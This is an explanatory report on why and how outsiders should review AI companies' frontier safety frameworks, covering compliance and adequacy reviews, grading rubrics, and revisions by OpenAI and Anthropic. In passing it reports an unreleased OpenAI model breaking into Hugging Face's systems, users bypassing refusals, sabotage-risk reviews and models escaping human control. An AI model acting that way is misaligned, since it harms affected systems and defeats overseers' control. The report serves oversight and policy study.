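# Governance scholars' arguments for external review of AI companies' safety frameworks

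## Why scholars say companies should not be the only judges of their own safety

A safety framework is an AI company's written policy for keeping severe risks from its frontier AI models at a level the company considers acceptable. Frontier models are general-purpose models that are among the most advanced, and they could endanger the public, for instance by helping a non-expert make a biological weapon. Anthropic and OpenAI published their frameworks in 2023, Google DeepMind followed in 2024, and Amazon, xAI, NVIDIA and others have since written their own. Researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), legal scholars and others argue that people outside the companies should check both the frameworks and how the companies apply them.

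*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, shows that the companies' frameworks have much in common. They centre on capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability that trigger stronger safeguards. Each company promises to test for these abilities at stated times, and thoroughly enough not to underestimate the model. If a model crosses a threshold, the company promises better security to prevent theft of the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and measures to keep users from drawing on the dangerous ability. In early versions, companies also promised to pause release, or even development, if the safeguards were not ready. The early documents contained little about accountability. In its 2024 edition, METR found intentions to "explore" oversight by third parties or boards.

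A company with a safety framework is in effect its own regulator, since it sets, applies and enforces the rules. Suppose the framework sets a threshold at a model that gives a novice substantial help towards making a biological weapon. The company's employees decide what "substantial" means and choose the test. They interpret an ambiguous result, perhaps two weeks before a planned release, and their managers decide whether the safeguards are adequate. If the threshold then looks too strict, the company can rewrite it.

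External review can mean several things, and the arguments for it do not support them all equally. Testing a model shows what the model can do. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) uses "compliance review" to mean an independent outsider's assessment of whether a company does what its framework says. In an adequacy review, the outsider judges whether the framework, and the way the company applies it, is good enough to control the risks. A company that sets its thresholds too high for any model to reach could pass a compliance review every year and still deserve to fail an adequacy review. "Audit" usually means a more formal check against a set standard or a legal duty, though much of the literature uses the word loosely.

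### The 2023 case for regulation

Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues made the most influential early argument in *Frontier AI Regulation*, published in July 2023, a few months before the first safety frameworks. They wrote that self-regulation was a useful first step but would probably not suffice. Their case starts from three problems with the technology.

One reason scholars give for external review is that dangerous capabilities can appear unexpectedly. A model's average error falls smoothly as developers add computing power and data, but particular skills can improve abruptly. They cite modular arithmetic, unscrambling words and answering questions in Farsi, though they acknowledge that other researchers dispute whether such jumps are real. Users also keep finding abilities after release, by giving the model tools, training it further on specialised data, or telling it to reason step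 by step, so nobody can test in advance for everything a general-purpose model might do.

Safe deployment is hard as well. Developers cannot specify exactly the behaviour they want, users find wordings that bypass a model's refusals, and whether a persuasive text is an office memo or propaganda can depend on facts the developer never sees. Models also spread quickly. Because a frontier model is expensive to train but cheap to run, far more people can misuse one than can build one. Meta gave selected researchers access to the weights of its LLaMA model in February 2023, and within a week users had posted them on public websites. Thieves can also steal a model before its developer releases it.

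A developer may unknowingly release a model with a dangerous ability, fail to contain it, and then be unable to withdraw it. Anderljung and colleagues conclude that oversight has to begin during development, and that rules for particular sectors, such as law enforcement, would not address some of the most serious risks.

The argument so far shows that mistakes could be serious and irreversible, but not that an outsider would make fewer of them than the company's own staff, who know the model best. The case for external review therefore also relies on the claim that independent scrutiny makes a risk assessment more thorough and objective and gives the public some way to hold the company to account.

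Their remedy has three building blocks. Experts from industry, universities and civil society develop safety standards, which may later become law. Regulators gain visibility into what the companies are doing, through disclosure duties, audits and protection for whistleblowers. Finally, some mechanism makes companies comply, and here the authors describe a ladder of increasing severity:

- **Voluntary certification.** Governments encourage companies to adopt standards, and third parties or industry bodies assess whether they meet them.
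- **A supervisory authority.** An agency can demand information, inspect sites, require audits, name offenders publicly, fine them and, in grave cases, shut them out of the market.
- **Licensing.** A company needs the government's permission before it widely deploys a frontier model, much as a drug maker does before it sells a drug, and possibly before it develops one.

"Frontier AI Regulation: Managing Emerging Risks to Public Safety" extends licensing to the development of models as well as their release, because companies use models internally before releasing them and because models can be stolen. It compares this to the special certificate that an experimental aircraft needs in the United States before anyone may test it. But the paper would reserve licensing for the highest-risk activities, where other approaches look inadequate, and says it could be excessive for the models of 2023.

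Outside reviewers could work at any of these levels, so a reader can accept the paper's case for scrutiny and reject its case for licences. The paper gives five conditions for useful scrutiny. Reviewers need experience with the most advanced models, because discovering what a new model can do is something of an art. They need enough access to test the model under realistic conditions, including the features that users would get. They need money, information and time, since a shallow audit gives false assurance. Their results must reach the public or a regulator, with due care for privacy, trade secrets and details that would help an attacker. And because companies keep updating models after release, reviewers must be able to assess a proposed change quickly, before it takes effect.

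The five conditions do not include independence, although the section's heading uses the word "independent". The authors do not say who should choose the reviewer or who should pay. The conditions also fit testing models better than reviewing companies. The paper mentions audits of risk assessment procedures, but the frameworks that a compliance reviewer would check did not yet exist when it was written.

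### Why not leave it to liability or disclosure?

The 2023 paper focuses more on the technology than on why companies in particular might judge badly. Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) address this in *From Principles to Rules* with three reasons why policymakers should not rely on self-regulation. The chapter also recommends close oversight by regulators and third parties. All three reasons support government action, but not necessarily outside review, since a government could instead make companies pay for harm or publish what they know.

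The first reason, and the one that most directly supports outside review, is misaligned incentives. Schuett and colleagues argue that without regulation, the market will probably push developers to spend too little on safety, especially if they believe they are in a winner-takes-all race. Someone who gains from a release should not be the only one deciding whether a test result permits it. Disclosure is only a limited remedy, because the company still chooses what to test and how to describe the results, and readers cannot tell a careful summary from a flattering one. The same reasoning also counts against a reviewer who depends on the company for the next contract.

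Another concern is harm to third parties, because people who never bought or used a model may be harmed by a disaster it helps to cause. Economists usually propose liability, which gives developers a reason to take care by making them pay for the harm. The chapter argues that the costs may exceed what a developer can pay. If a model has probability *p* of causing harm *H*, a fully liable developer expects to pay *pH* and has reason to spend up to that amount on removing the risk. But if the developer's assets *A* are smaller than *H*, bankruptcy limits what it can pay to *A*, and its expected payment falls to *pA*. For example, if a model has a 1% chance of causing $2 trillion in damage and its developer is worth $200 billion, the expected harm is $20 billion, but the developer expects to pay only $2 billion. Other people bear the remaining $18 billion.

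For very large harms, liability alone is too weak, and it applies only after the harm has occurred. This is a good argument for prevention but a less complete one for external review, since a legislature could instead require insurance or particular safeguards. An insurer would presumably want its own inspection, however. For smaller harms, liability may provide most of the protection needed. In *Frontier AI Regulation*, a summary of the white paper, GovAI researchers Anderljung, Schuett and Trager list the proper role of liability among their open questions, including whether it could sometimes replace regulation.

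The last reason is democratic. Schuett and colleagues write that if frontier AI will transform society, democratic governments should have a say in how companies develop and deploy it, especially if a company succeeds in building AI that matches people across most cognitive tasks. Neither a company nor an audit firm has special authority to decide how much risk of a catastrophe is acceptable, and in exchange for what benefits. A private compliance review gives voters no say in that decision, because the reviewer takes the company's chosen level of risk as given. Giving them a say requires a public body that can judge whether the framework itself is adequate, and enough disclosure for the public to judge that body.

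### What experts thought in 2023

A 2023 survey provides some evidence of how widely specialists shared these views. For *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance*, Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) invited 92 experts from AI companies, universities and civil society to take a survey between 26 April and 8 May 2023, and 51 replied. They were asked how strongly they agreed or disagreed with 50 statements about what leading AI companies should do.

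Fifty of the 51 respondents, or 98%, agreed that companies should commission third-party audits of powerful models before deploying them. The same number backed external red teaming, in which outsiders try to provoke harmful behaviour. Of the 37 who answered an optional question about third-party audits of a company's governance structures, 32, or about 87%, supported them. That question was the closest to asking about reviews of a safety framework.

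These figures are high, but on average 85% of respondents agreed with each practice in the survey, and only one of the 50 failed to win a majority. Schuett and colleagues suspect that the abstract wording increased agreement. It is easy to agree that companies should commission audits when the survey does not specify who would do them, what they would cost or what would follow from a bad result. The survey also did not ask respondents for their reasons or whether the law should require any of the practices.

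The researchers chose respondents for their expertise and availability, and concede that they probably favoured experts they already knew. Twenty-five respondents worked at AI companies. Company staff supported the list as a whole more than academics did, though they seemed less supportive of telling a government before deploying a powerful model (a difference that was not statistically significant in so small a sample). Of the 33 respondents who agreed to be named, seven also co-wrote the July 2023 white paper, which cites the survey in support of external scrutiny, so the two documents are not fully independent evidence. The survey records what one small and fairly close-knit field thought in the spring of 2023, before any company had published a framework.

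### The objection that regulation protects the incumbents

The GovAI white paper by Anderljung and colleagues has several authors who worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, companies that the proposed rules would cover. Rules with high fixed costs can benefit a large firm, even one they regulate, if they keep smaller rivals out. Anderljung and colleagues write in their summary that the involvement of company staff invites the suspicion of bias, and that "this suspicion is healthy."

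Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the AI teaching and research group fast.ai, developed the suspicion into a full argument that same month. *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (Howard, 2023) grew out of a critical review of the white paper, whose authors had given Howard drafts. Howard argues that no one can guarantee a general-purpose model will never be used for harm, just as no one can guarantee this of a computer or a pen. Regulators who insist on safe models will therefore end up limiting full access to a few companies, while everyone else gets a narrow, controlled service. If AI becomes very powerful, so will those companies, and everyone who wants power will have a reason to steal the weights or take over the company. Licensing makes this worse, in Howard's view, because newcomers must ask permission to compete and whoever captures the licensing board controls the technology. Howard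 would regulate harmful uses, hold users liable, require disclosure when someone connects AI to sensitive infrastructure, and keep models open so that many people can study them.

Part of Howard's argument holds up well. The white paper lists concentration of power, regulatory capture and abuse by governments among its own risks, but only sketches its answers (attention to competition law, institutions that limit private influence). His claim that developing a model cannot be harmful, because only its use does damage, is weaker. It overlooks theft and internal use, the two reasons the white paper gives for starting early. Howard also argues for patience because "we have time", citing an estimate that transformative general AI has less than a 1% chance of arriving by 2043. The pace of progress since 2023 has made that estimate a poor reason to wait.

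The objection applies much more to licensing than to review, because a reviewer who checks whether a company kept its published promises has no say over who may train a model. Howard does not defend self-regulation either. He quotes with approval the policy scholar Marietje Schaake's remark that a bank chief who asked Congress to let banks write their own money-laundering rules would be "laughed out of the room". The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor take a similar position in *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks*. They regard the lobbying for licences as a form of regulatory capture that would let companies dismiss critics as uninformed outsiders. They want a diverse group of academics, companies and non-profits to develop and evaluate the most advanced models. People who disagree sharply about licences can therefore agree that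 companies should not be the only judges of their own safety.

Even a modest audit that a large company could easily afford could bankrupt a start-up. GovAI responds that frontier models cost so much to train that the rules would cover only a handful of rich companies, and that governments could subsidise any smaller companies affected. This works as long as frontier models stay expensive to train, but GovAI acknowledges in the white paper that this assumption is uncertain.

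A stronger objection is that strict rules could come too early. In 2023, methods for measuring dangerous capabilities were immature, and a law that prescribed them might have locked in bad practices. Anderljung and colleagues accept this and set preconditions for strict enforcement. Governments should first invest in standards and the evaluation methods they rely on, and create a process for regularly updating requirements with advice from technical experts. The regulator also needs enough skilled staff to argue with companies on equal terms, because an agency that depends on industry for its understanding is easy to capture. To reduce that risk, they suggest rotating officials between posts and requiring a waiting period before officials can work for firms they oversaw. Finally, the rules should burden developers, especially less wealthy ones, no more than their purpose requires.

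An adequacy review needs much of this groundwork because the reviewer must have some idea of what "good enough" means. A compliance review can begin with less, because the company has already written down the standard, however weak, and the reviewer only has to check whether the company met it.

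## How an outsider can check a safety framework and a company's conduct under it

In *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks*, Aidan Homewood of GovAI and 13 co-authors divide the task of checking whether a company follows its own safety framework into six decisions: who reviews the company, what information they see, how they make its promises testable, what the company publishes, whether a bad finding delays a release, and when reviews take place. They write for companies that commission a review voluntarily, and they suggest three levels of ambition for each decision.

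| Decision | Minimalist | More ambitious | Comprehensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer | A Big Four accounting firm | A Big Four firm with an AI evaluation firm | A Big Four firm with several kinds of specialist |
| Information | Structural | Structural and procedural, plus staff interviews | Structural, procedural, operational and technical |
| Test | The promises as written | A short list of controls | A detailed list of controls |
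| Publication | The fact that a review took place | The overall result, with a summary for selected outsiders | A summary, with fuller results for selected outsiders |
| Response to failure | No delay | Delay until a few key areas comply | Delay until a wider set of key areas complies |
| Timing | Whenever the company chooses | Every 12 months | Every 12 months |

Companies can combine options from different columns, within limits. For example, a reviewer who sees only organisation charts cannot test detailed controls and has little need for AI specialists.

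### Who reviews, and what they see

The Big Four (KPMG, EY, PwC and Deloitte) audit nearly all large companies. They know how to run a compliance review and keep secrets, and they have reputations to protect, but they know little about frontier AI. Evaluation firms such as METR and Apollo Research know the models well but had no experience of compliance reviews when the paper appeared in 2025. Law firms are good at interviewing staff and can often keep what they learn confidential under attorney-client privilege, which may encourage candour inside the company but doesn't help the public. Homewood and colleagues also consider consultancies, security auditors and firms that audit everyday AI products, and rate none of them highly on both AI and compliance. They therefore favour pairing an accounting firm with specialists, although it can become unclear who is responsible when several firms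 share a review.

Reviewers can draw on four kinds of information. Structural sources, such as board minutes and organisation charts, show how the company intends to govern safety. Procedural sources, such as process documents and approval emails, show whether it has set up the necessary steps. Operational sources show what staff actually do, and reviewers gather them by interviewing people, sitting in on meetings and following a piece of work from start to finish. Technical sources include test results, system logs and the models themselves. Reviewers who investigate in more depth can be more confident in their findings, but they also handle more sensitive information.

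A recent lapse at Anthropic suggests that a review of paperwork could miss a great deal. In August 2026 the company disclosed an eleven-month gap in its classifiers, the filters that help stop people from using its models to make chemical and biological weapons. It had not noticed the gap earlier, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Reviewers reading board minutes would probably not have found a problem that management did not know about, but they might have found it in system logs.

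Giving outside reviewers access to a company's systems and documents creates security risks. Homewood and colleagues cite a count of 247 security incidents that third parties caused at public companies between 2000 and 2020. In one case they describe, an insider at Amazon Web Services spotted a misconfiguration during a compliance review and later used it to access banking data at Capital One. A leak from an AI company could expose model weights or unpublished training methods. The company can reduce these risks with measures used in other sensitive industries, such as vetting reviewers, logging every file they open, having them read documents in a supervised room, and dividing the work so that each person sees only part of the material.

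### One promise, three verdicts

Consider an invented company, Larkfield, which promises in its framework that the safety case for each model will remain accurate after release. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. It can go out of date, for instance when users discover new ways to draw on the model's abilities. Homewood and colleagues use a mock objective of this kind and list five controls, or concrete measures, that would support it:

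- The company has named two team members to monitor the safety case.
- The on-call engineer has a protocol for escalating incidents.
- Product managers have a system for sorting user feedback.
- Staff review the threat model (the company's account of who might cause harm, and how) every quarter.
- Staff meet after each release to check the safety case.

Suppose the reviewer finds four of these in place, but Larkfield last reviewed its threat model seven months ago.

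If the reviewer grades the promise as written, the verdict depends heavily on the reviewer. Nobody has shown that the safety case is wrong, so a lenient reviewer would pass it, but a stricter one might write "partially compliant". This method requires few resources, and outsiders can easily match the verdict to the promise, but Larkfield learns little from it about what to fix.

Checking the controls one by one gives four passes and one failure, the threat review, so Larkfield knows exactly what is missing. But a score of four out of five gives every control equal weight, and the threat review may well be the most likely to catch a danger before it becomes an incident. Homewood and colleagues also envisage the reviewer testing a random set of controls. A reviewer who tests three of Larkfield's five has a 40% chance of missing the gap, because four of the ten possible selections leave out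 the threat review.

The last method scores how mature a process is. At level 1, staff improvise. At level 2, the process is written down and staff can repeat it. At level 3, they follow it consistently and measure how well it works. Level 4 adds continuous improvement based on data, and level 5 means outsiders have verified the process as best in class. Companies often set level 3 as the target. Larkfield has written its process down but has not followed it consistently, so it scores 2 and fails. Homewood and colleagues think this method is probably more than a compliance review needs, since the company has to define several levels when only one decides whether it complies.

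Different methods have produced a pass, a single named defect and a fail from the same facts. Whoever picks the method therefore has a lot of influence over the verdict. In a voluntary review, the company picks the method, and it may also write the controls.

### What happens to the release

Larkfield plans to release its next model on 15 March. The reviewer reports on 1 March that the threat review is missing, and doing that review properly will take until 29 March.

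If Larkfield has not committed to any delay, it releases the model on 15 March with the gap still open. If it has promised to wait until it complies in key areas, the release moves to 29 March only if safety cases are on the list of key areas it drew up beforehand. Under the strictest rule, every finding blocks the release, so Larkfield might finish the threat review on 29 March and still have to wait because another department is behind with its training records. Even the comprehensive version does not include this rule, which gives the strongest incentive to comply but is burdensome and could turn staff against reviews.

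Any delay rule also gives Larkfield a reason to rush through a superficial threat review by 14 March. Such a rule delays the release only if the verdict is bad. If the lenient reviewer had passed the promise as written, Larkfield would release the model on 15 March under all three rules. Homewood and colleagues let the company decide which findings it agrees with before it delays anything, so the company keeps much of the power it had before the review.

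A company can publish nothing about a review, announce only that it took place, or release a summary or a detailed report. A reasonable argument for secrecy is that staff may speak more openly if the findings stay private. The results of nuclear operators' international peer reviews are confidential, though a plant may disclose that it had one. But if Larkfield disclosed only that a review took place, it could truthfully announce that a famous accounting firm had reviewed its compliance without revealing the result, and many readers would assume that it had passed. A summary in the reviewer's own words would be harder to slant.

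The timing of a review affects what the reviewer finds. A company that chooses its own dates can wait until things look good. Annual reviews prevent that, though staff may behave better just before the reviewer arrives. If a planned release triggers the review, that extra care is an advantage because it comes when it matters most. But companies will resist anything that could delay a launch. Frequent changes to a framework also complicate annual reviews. Anthropic put five versions of its framework into effect between February and July 2026, so a reviewer would first have to establish which version applied on each day.

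Homewood and colleagues think leading companies could manage either the minimalist or the more ambitious version in a first review. The minimalist version is feasible partly because it requires so little. It might show that a committee is missing, but it could not establish whether the company tests its models as promised.

### How a review can mislead

Much of the evidence that reviews improve behaviour comes from other fields. Homewood and colleagues cite research in which employees performed better when they expected an audit, and note that staff may tell reviewers about problems they have kept from senior managers. They also argue that a credible review could ease the race between companies, because each would have evidence that its rivals were keeping their promises.

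Vague promises are the most basic obstacle to checking a company's conduct. A company that says it "may" consult outside experts complies whether or not it consults them. OpenAI called the risk thresholds in its first framework "speculative", which made it hard to say whether a model had crossed one. Homewood and colleagues recommend replacing optional clauses with conditional ones that require the company to take a specific step if a specific event occurs. They also recommend that reviewers list every promise that was too unclear to test. This seems especially useful, because reviewers can then report the lack of clarity as a finding when they can't judge whether the company kept a promise.

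Staff may withhold information from a reviewer because they fear retaliation or think speaking up will change nothing. The whole team also has a reason to keep quiet if a release would raise the company's value. Lawyers add to the caution, since a record that the company knew about a danger and did nothing could help prove negligence in court. Companies can offer anonymous surveys and private interviews, protect whistleblowers, and explain what confidentiality agreements allow employees to tell a reviewer. Homewood and colleagues also suggest bonuses for compliance, though a bonus that depends on a clean review would give staff another reason to hide problems.

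A review can also be wrong. A reviewer may fail a company that has kept its promises, which damages its reputation unfairly. Passing a company that has broken its promises is more dangerous, because the company and the public then relax. A reviewer may make this mistake because they have too little access or expertise, or because they want to keep the client. The paper recommends giving reviewers better access, using more than one reviewer, barring reviewers from other paid work for the company, and stating plainly where the evidence was insufficient.

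### Full compliance with a weak framework

Anthropic's review of its first year under its safety policy illustrates what compliance findings look like. Anthropic (2026) lists four shortfalls it identified in 2024 on the page where it tracks changes to the policy. For example, it had finished one round of tests three days late, and some tests lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities. Anthropic judged that all four posed minimal risk, and it extended the interval between tests from three months to six. An outside reviewer could easily have confirmed the dates, but a compliance review does not assess whether it is safe to rely on tests that may understate a model's abilities, or to test half as often.

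Larkfield could raise its score by promising less. If it replaced its promise about safety cases with a promise to hold a meeting after each release, its score would go from four out of five to one out of one. If failing a review has consequences, the company has a reason to do so.

The July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* provides for a third-party review roughly once a year that covers "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". The policy also requires the company to publish a roadmap of safety goals, which Anthropic describes as "not hard commitments". A reviewer can therefore check whether Anthropic published the roadmap and reported its progress, but missing a goal would not be a breach. G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates, has also promised annual external audits of compliance. As of December 2026, neither company appears to have published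 the findings of a completed review or audit.

### Judging whether the framework is good enough

An adequacy reviewer would instead ask Larkfield whether a threat review every three months is often enough, and whether the five controls would keep a safety case accurate if staff carried out all of them. *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) offers reviewers seven criteria for such questions, divided into 21 indicators.

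Two criteria concern effectiveness. A framework is credible if following it would keep risks acceptable. To judge this, the reviewer looks for a clear causal explanation, empirical evidence and expert agreement. A framework is robust if it allows for error, for example through safety margins and overlapping safeguards. Three more criteria concern whether the company will adhere to the framework: how feasible the promises are, how likely staff are to comply, and whether the people responsible have enough resources and autonomy. The remaining two, transparency and external scrutiny, concern what outsiders can verify.

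Reviewers grade each criterion from A to F. An A means that any further improvement would be marginal and that the company's effort clearly matches the stakes, and an F means that almost every part needs work. Alaga and colleagues propose three ways to set the grades. In a survey, independent experts, ideally more than 20, grade the framework separately. A Delphi study adds a workshop, after which the experts may revise their grades. The workshop exposes them to new arguments, though some may defer to the most prominent participant. In an audit, the auditors get confidential documents and interviews, which they need to judge resources or compliance, but they depend on the company's cooperation.

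The authors acknowledge that the rubric's criteria are abstract, that few people have the expertise to apply them, and that two competent graders could easily disagree about whether a framework deserves a C or a D. The rubric also contains no examples of good commitments, so a company with a poor grade learns what to improve but not how. The authors advise against a single overall grade, because a framework with an F for credibility and robustness would not deserve praise even if it had an A for everything else.

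For readers who want a total anyway, they suggest multiplying the scores for effectiveness, adherence and assurance, each with its own weight. Multiplying lowers the total for a serious weakness more than averaging does. On a scale from 0 to 1, a framework that scores 0.1, 0.9 and 0.9 has a higher average than one that scores 0.6 three times (0.63 against 0.60), but a much lower product (0.08 against 0.22). However, the weights in their formula cannot change the ranking, because they multiply every framework's total by the same constant. Making effectiveness count for more would require exponents.

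Alaga and colleagues graded only hypothetical frameworks. They would leave the final judgement on real ones to governments, with input from academia and civil society.

### Scores for what companies have promised

SaferAI, an organisation that rates AI companies' risk management, has scored real frameworks on a more detailed scheme. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (December 2025), Stelling, Murray and colleagues scored 12 companies' frameworks from 0% to 100% on each of 65 criteria, most of them adapted from practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Two further researchers checked the scores for consistency. Anthropic scored highest overall with 34%, followed by OpenAI with 33%. The median was 18%, and Cohere scored lowest with 8%. A company that matched the best of the 12 frameworks on every criterion would have scored 54%.

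On external audit the companies differed widely:

| Company | Score for external audit commitments |
|---|---|
| G42 | 90% |
| Anthropic | 75% |
| OpenAI | 50% |
| Cohere | 25% |
| Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, xAI | 10% each |

G42 earned its score by promising annual external audits and outside advice on its assessments. Anthropic lost marks because its reviewers would look only at procedure. OpenAI promised outside checks of its security and safeguards, but not an audit of whether it follows its framework. All 12 companies scored zero on a related criterion, a commitment to let outside evaluators report without interference.

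These figures measure written promises, and Stelling and colleagues say that conduct may be better or worse. They point out that xAI released its Grok 4 model without a model card, the document that normally reports test results, although it had committed to sharing such results. The scores also don't measure quality, since a company could earn a high mark for promising an audit and then hire a weak auditor. G42's top score deserves some extra caution because SaferAI helped write its framework, as the study discloses. Anthropic's 75% is for its May 2025 policy, which it has since replaced.

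### What a completed outside review found

METR has published several outside reviews of particular arguments about risk, but not of whole frameworks. METR (2025) examined Anthropic's case that its models were unlikely to commit sabotage leading to a catastrophe, and METR (2026) did the same for a later model after reading an unredacted report. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI also took part in the pilot risk assessment behind METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026).

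The most revealing example is METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic had concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 and the company's weaker models posed a very low risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. Its models had become too capable for most of the relevant tests, so it relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The key question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. The lowest available answer was "unlikely", which meant a chance below 50%, so an employee who put the chance at 1% would have given the same answer as one who put it at 49%.

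Five employees at first gave a higher answer. Anthropic followed up with them and then reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold. METR learned from correspondence with Anthropic that one of the five had never directly answered the question, and METR expected the company to correct the report. METR agreed that the risk was very low, but largely because of other evidence, including its own tests and months of public use without credible reports of the model automating a dangerous field. It found the evidence in Anthropic's report inadequate to support the conclusion.

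A compliance reviewer would probably have found little wrong here, since Anthropic had published a report with its evidence and reasoning. Finding the flaw took someone who understood both surveys and frontier models and could see unpublished material. But METR finished its review on 27 April, long after the model's release, so its findings could not have influenced the decision to launch. Anthropic also had the right to veto publication but did not use it.

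Under its July 2026 policy, Anthropic will let outside reviewers of its risk reports publish anything except confidential information. It has to commission such a review if a model crosses the company's threshold for automating AI research and the public version of the report leaves out important information. Otherwise, it has to commission one only if the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body separate from Anthropic's board, asks for it.

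## Who should control changes to a safety framework

A compliance reviewer checks whether a company follows its safety framework, but the company can usually rewrite that framework whenever it likes. Often it has a good reason, such as better tests or a risk that nobody foresaw. It may also want to escape a promise that has become inconvenient. Outsiders can find it hard to tell why a company made a change, as revisions by OpenAI and Anthropic illustrate.

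### What companies have changed

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company may reduce the safeguards it requires for its own models if another developer releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards. The first version, from 2023, had no such provision. OpenAI must first confirm that the rival has released such a model, and judge that the reduction would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the reduction and remain more protective than the rival. OpenAI itself decides whether these conditions are met. It argues that a careless rival raises the risk for everyone, which limits what its own safeguards can achieve. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause.

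Anthropic made a larger change in February 2026, when its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) dropped a promise "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm unless" its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. That promise had implied that Anthropic would otherwise pause. The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and Anthropic writes of the industry-wide measures that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally." Anthropic used to commit to security strong enough to stop a hostile state from stealing model weights, but now only recommends it. It still promises to delay a highly capable model if the company is clearly ahead of every competitor, or if all its relevant competitors have strong safety measures that it has yet to match, but it makes no such promise for a close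 race against a careless rival.

Anthropic argues that if it paused while others carried on, the least careful companies would set the pace and it would lose its ability to do safety research. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, report another of its reasons, which is that a company has an incentive not to admit its model has crossed a threshold when crossing it triggers a pause or very costly safeguards. They also point out that the old promise was weaker than many people believed, because the 2023 policy allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", and the 2024 version extended this to cases where a rival was about to pass a threshold without equivalent safeguards.

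The revision that introduced Anthropic's risk reports and roadmap of safety goals also weakened its commitments. Williams and Freund, both of GovAI, at first viewed the revision rather negatively, but became more positive because they prefer an honest policy to a promise the company would not keep. They still worry that other companies will copy the weaker commitments without the added transparency. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, also preferred that Anthropic weaken the policy openly, especially over changing it quietly just before a release. Under Anthropic's rules, the board approves changes after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, and the company publishes the new version by the day it takes effect, so outsiders may get no warning.

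OpenAI's changes in 2026 went mostly in the other direction. In its 2025 framework, it had promised to "halt further development" of any model with a Critical level of cyber ability until it had specified adequate safeguards and security controls. On 7 August 2026, it determined that a model called Astra might have reached that level. Another unreleased OpenAI model had recently broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI reported in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had paused some training for two weeks and put its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on hold. Much of the work on Astra stopped until it could meet new security requirements, but work that already met them continued.

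OpenAI wrote those requirements and judged which work met them. Whether it kept its promise to halt depends on whether the requirements amounted to the adequate controls it had promised in 2025, and outsiders had little way to judge that.

OpenAI said it needed an approach that went beyond its current framework. It was rewriting the document because models were approaching or reaching thresholds that mostly dated from 2023, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). In September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed the Critical rating, and its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out safeguards for research, internal use and public release. OpenAI had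 changed its practice while it was still rewriting the framework, so a regulator with power only over amendments would have had nothing to decide in August.

### Measuring risk against rivals

A clause like OpenAI's allows a company to weaken its safeguards without amending its framework. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, found that at least six of the 13 organisations with frameworks referred in some way to marginal risk, which is the risk a model adds to what competitors' models already pose.

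To apply such a clause properly, a company has to know that the rival's model is dangerous, that the rival's safeguards are weaker, and that lowering its own safeguards would leave the total risk about the same. Companies struggle to measure even their own models' abilities, and rivals keep many safeguards secret. The total risk may also rise when a second company relaxes its safeguards. Criminals may not know which model is most dangerous, or may combine two models with different strengths. Accidents become more common as more people use risky models. If two models each carry an independent 1% chance of escaping human control, the chance that at least one escapes is about 2%.

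Small concessions also compound. If each of ten decisions raises the total risk by 3%, the total rises by 34%, even though each company could call its own contribution negligible. OpenAI's promise to remain more protective than its rival doesn't solve this, because companies would still measure themselves against the least careful one. Stelling and colleagues also warn that such comparisons could lead companies to weaken their standards collectively. Williams and colleagues remark that an aviation company could hardly persuade a regulator to accept weaker safety measures by pointing out that a competitor had caused more deaths.

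A regulator that could demand confidential information from every company could check a claim about a rival better than the company making the claim. This is a strong reason to involve a regulator when a company uses a clause that depends on such a claim, as well as when it changes the clause's text.

### Companies write the details and regulators correct them

A legislature could take control of revisions from companies by writing the detailed rules itself. Schuett and colleagues advise against doing this too early. They compare principle-based regulation, in which the law sets a broad aim such as "frontier AI systems should be safe and secure", with rule-based regulation, which might prescribe the exact protocol for testing a model. Rules give companies certainty, but they can quickly become outdated and encourage box-ticking. Principles adapt better but are harder to enforce, because someone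 has to judge whether each company has met them.

"From Principles to Rules: A Regulatory Approach for Frontier AI" recommends that lawmakers begin mainly with broad principles, though some requirements could be specific rules from the start. It also recommends that regulators and third parties closely oversee how companies apply the principles, and that governments urgently build up regulators' expertise. Over time, it says, the law should probably become more specific.

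Schuett and colleagues assume that the risks are poorly understood and changing quickly, that many safety practices are still new, and that companies are best placed to improve them, so companies should write the detailed policies at first. They also assume that companies' incentives conflict with the public interest, so someone else has to oversee the result. They assume that regulators lack expertise and information but can judge a company's practices better than they can write detailed rules, and that companies can cope with not knowing exactly what a regulator will accept.

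Stricter rules become more attractive if any of these assumptions fails. For example, once experts agree on how to test for a particular ability, the law can require that test. The assumption about regulators' judgement seems the most likely to fail, because a regulator may lack the expertise and access that METR needed to find the flaw in Anthropic's staff survey.

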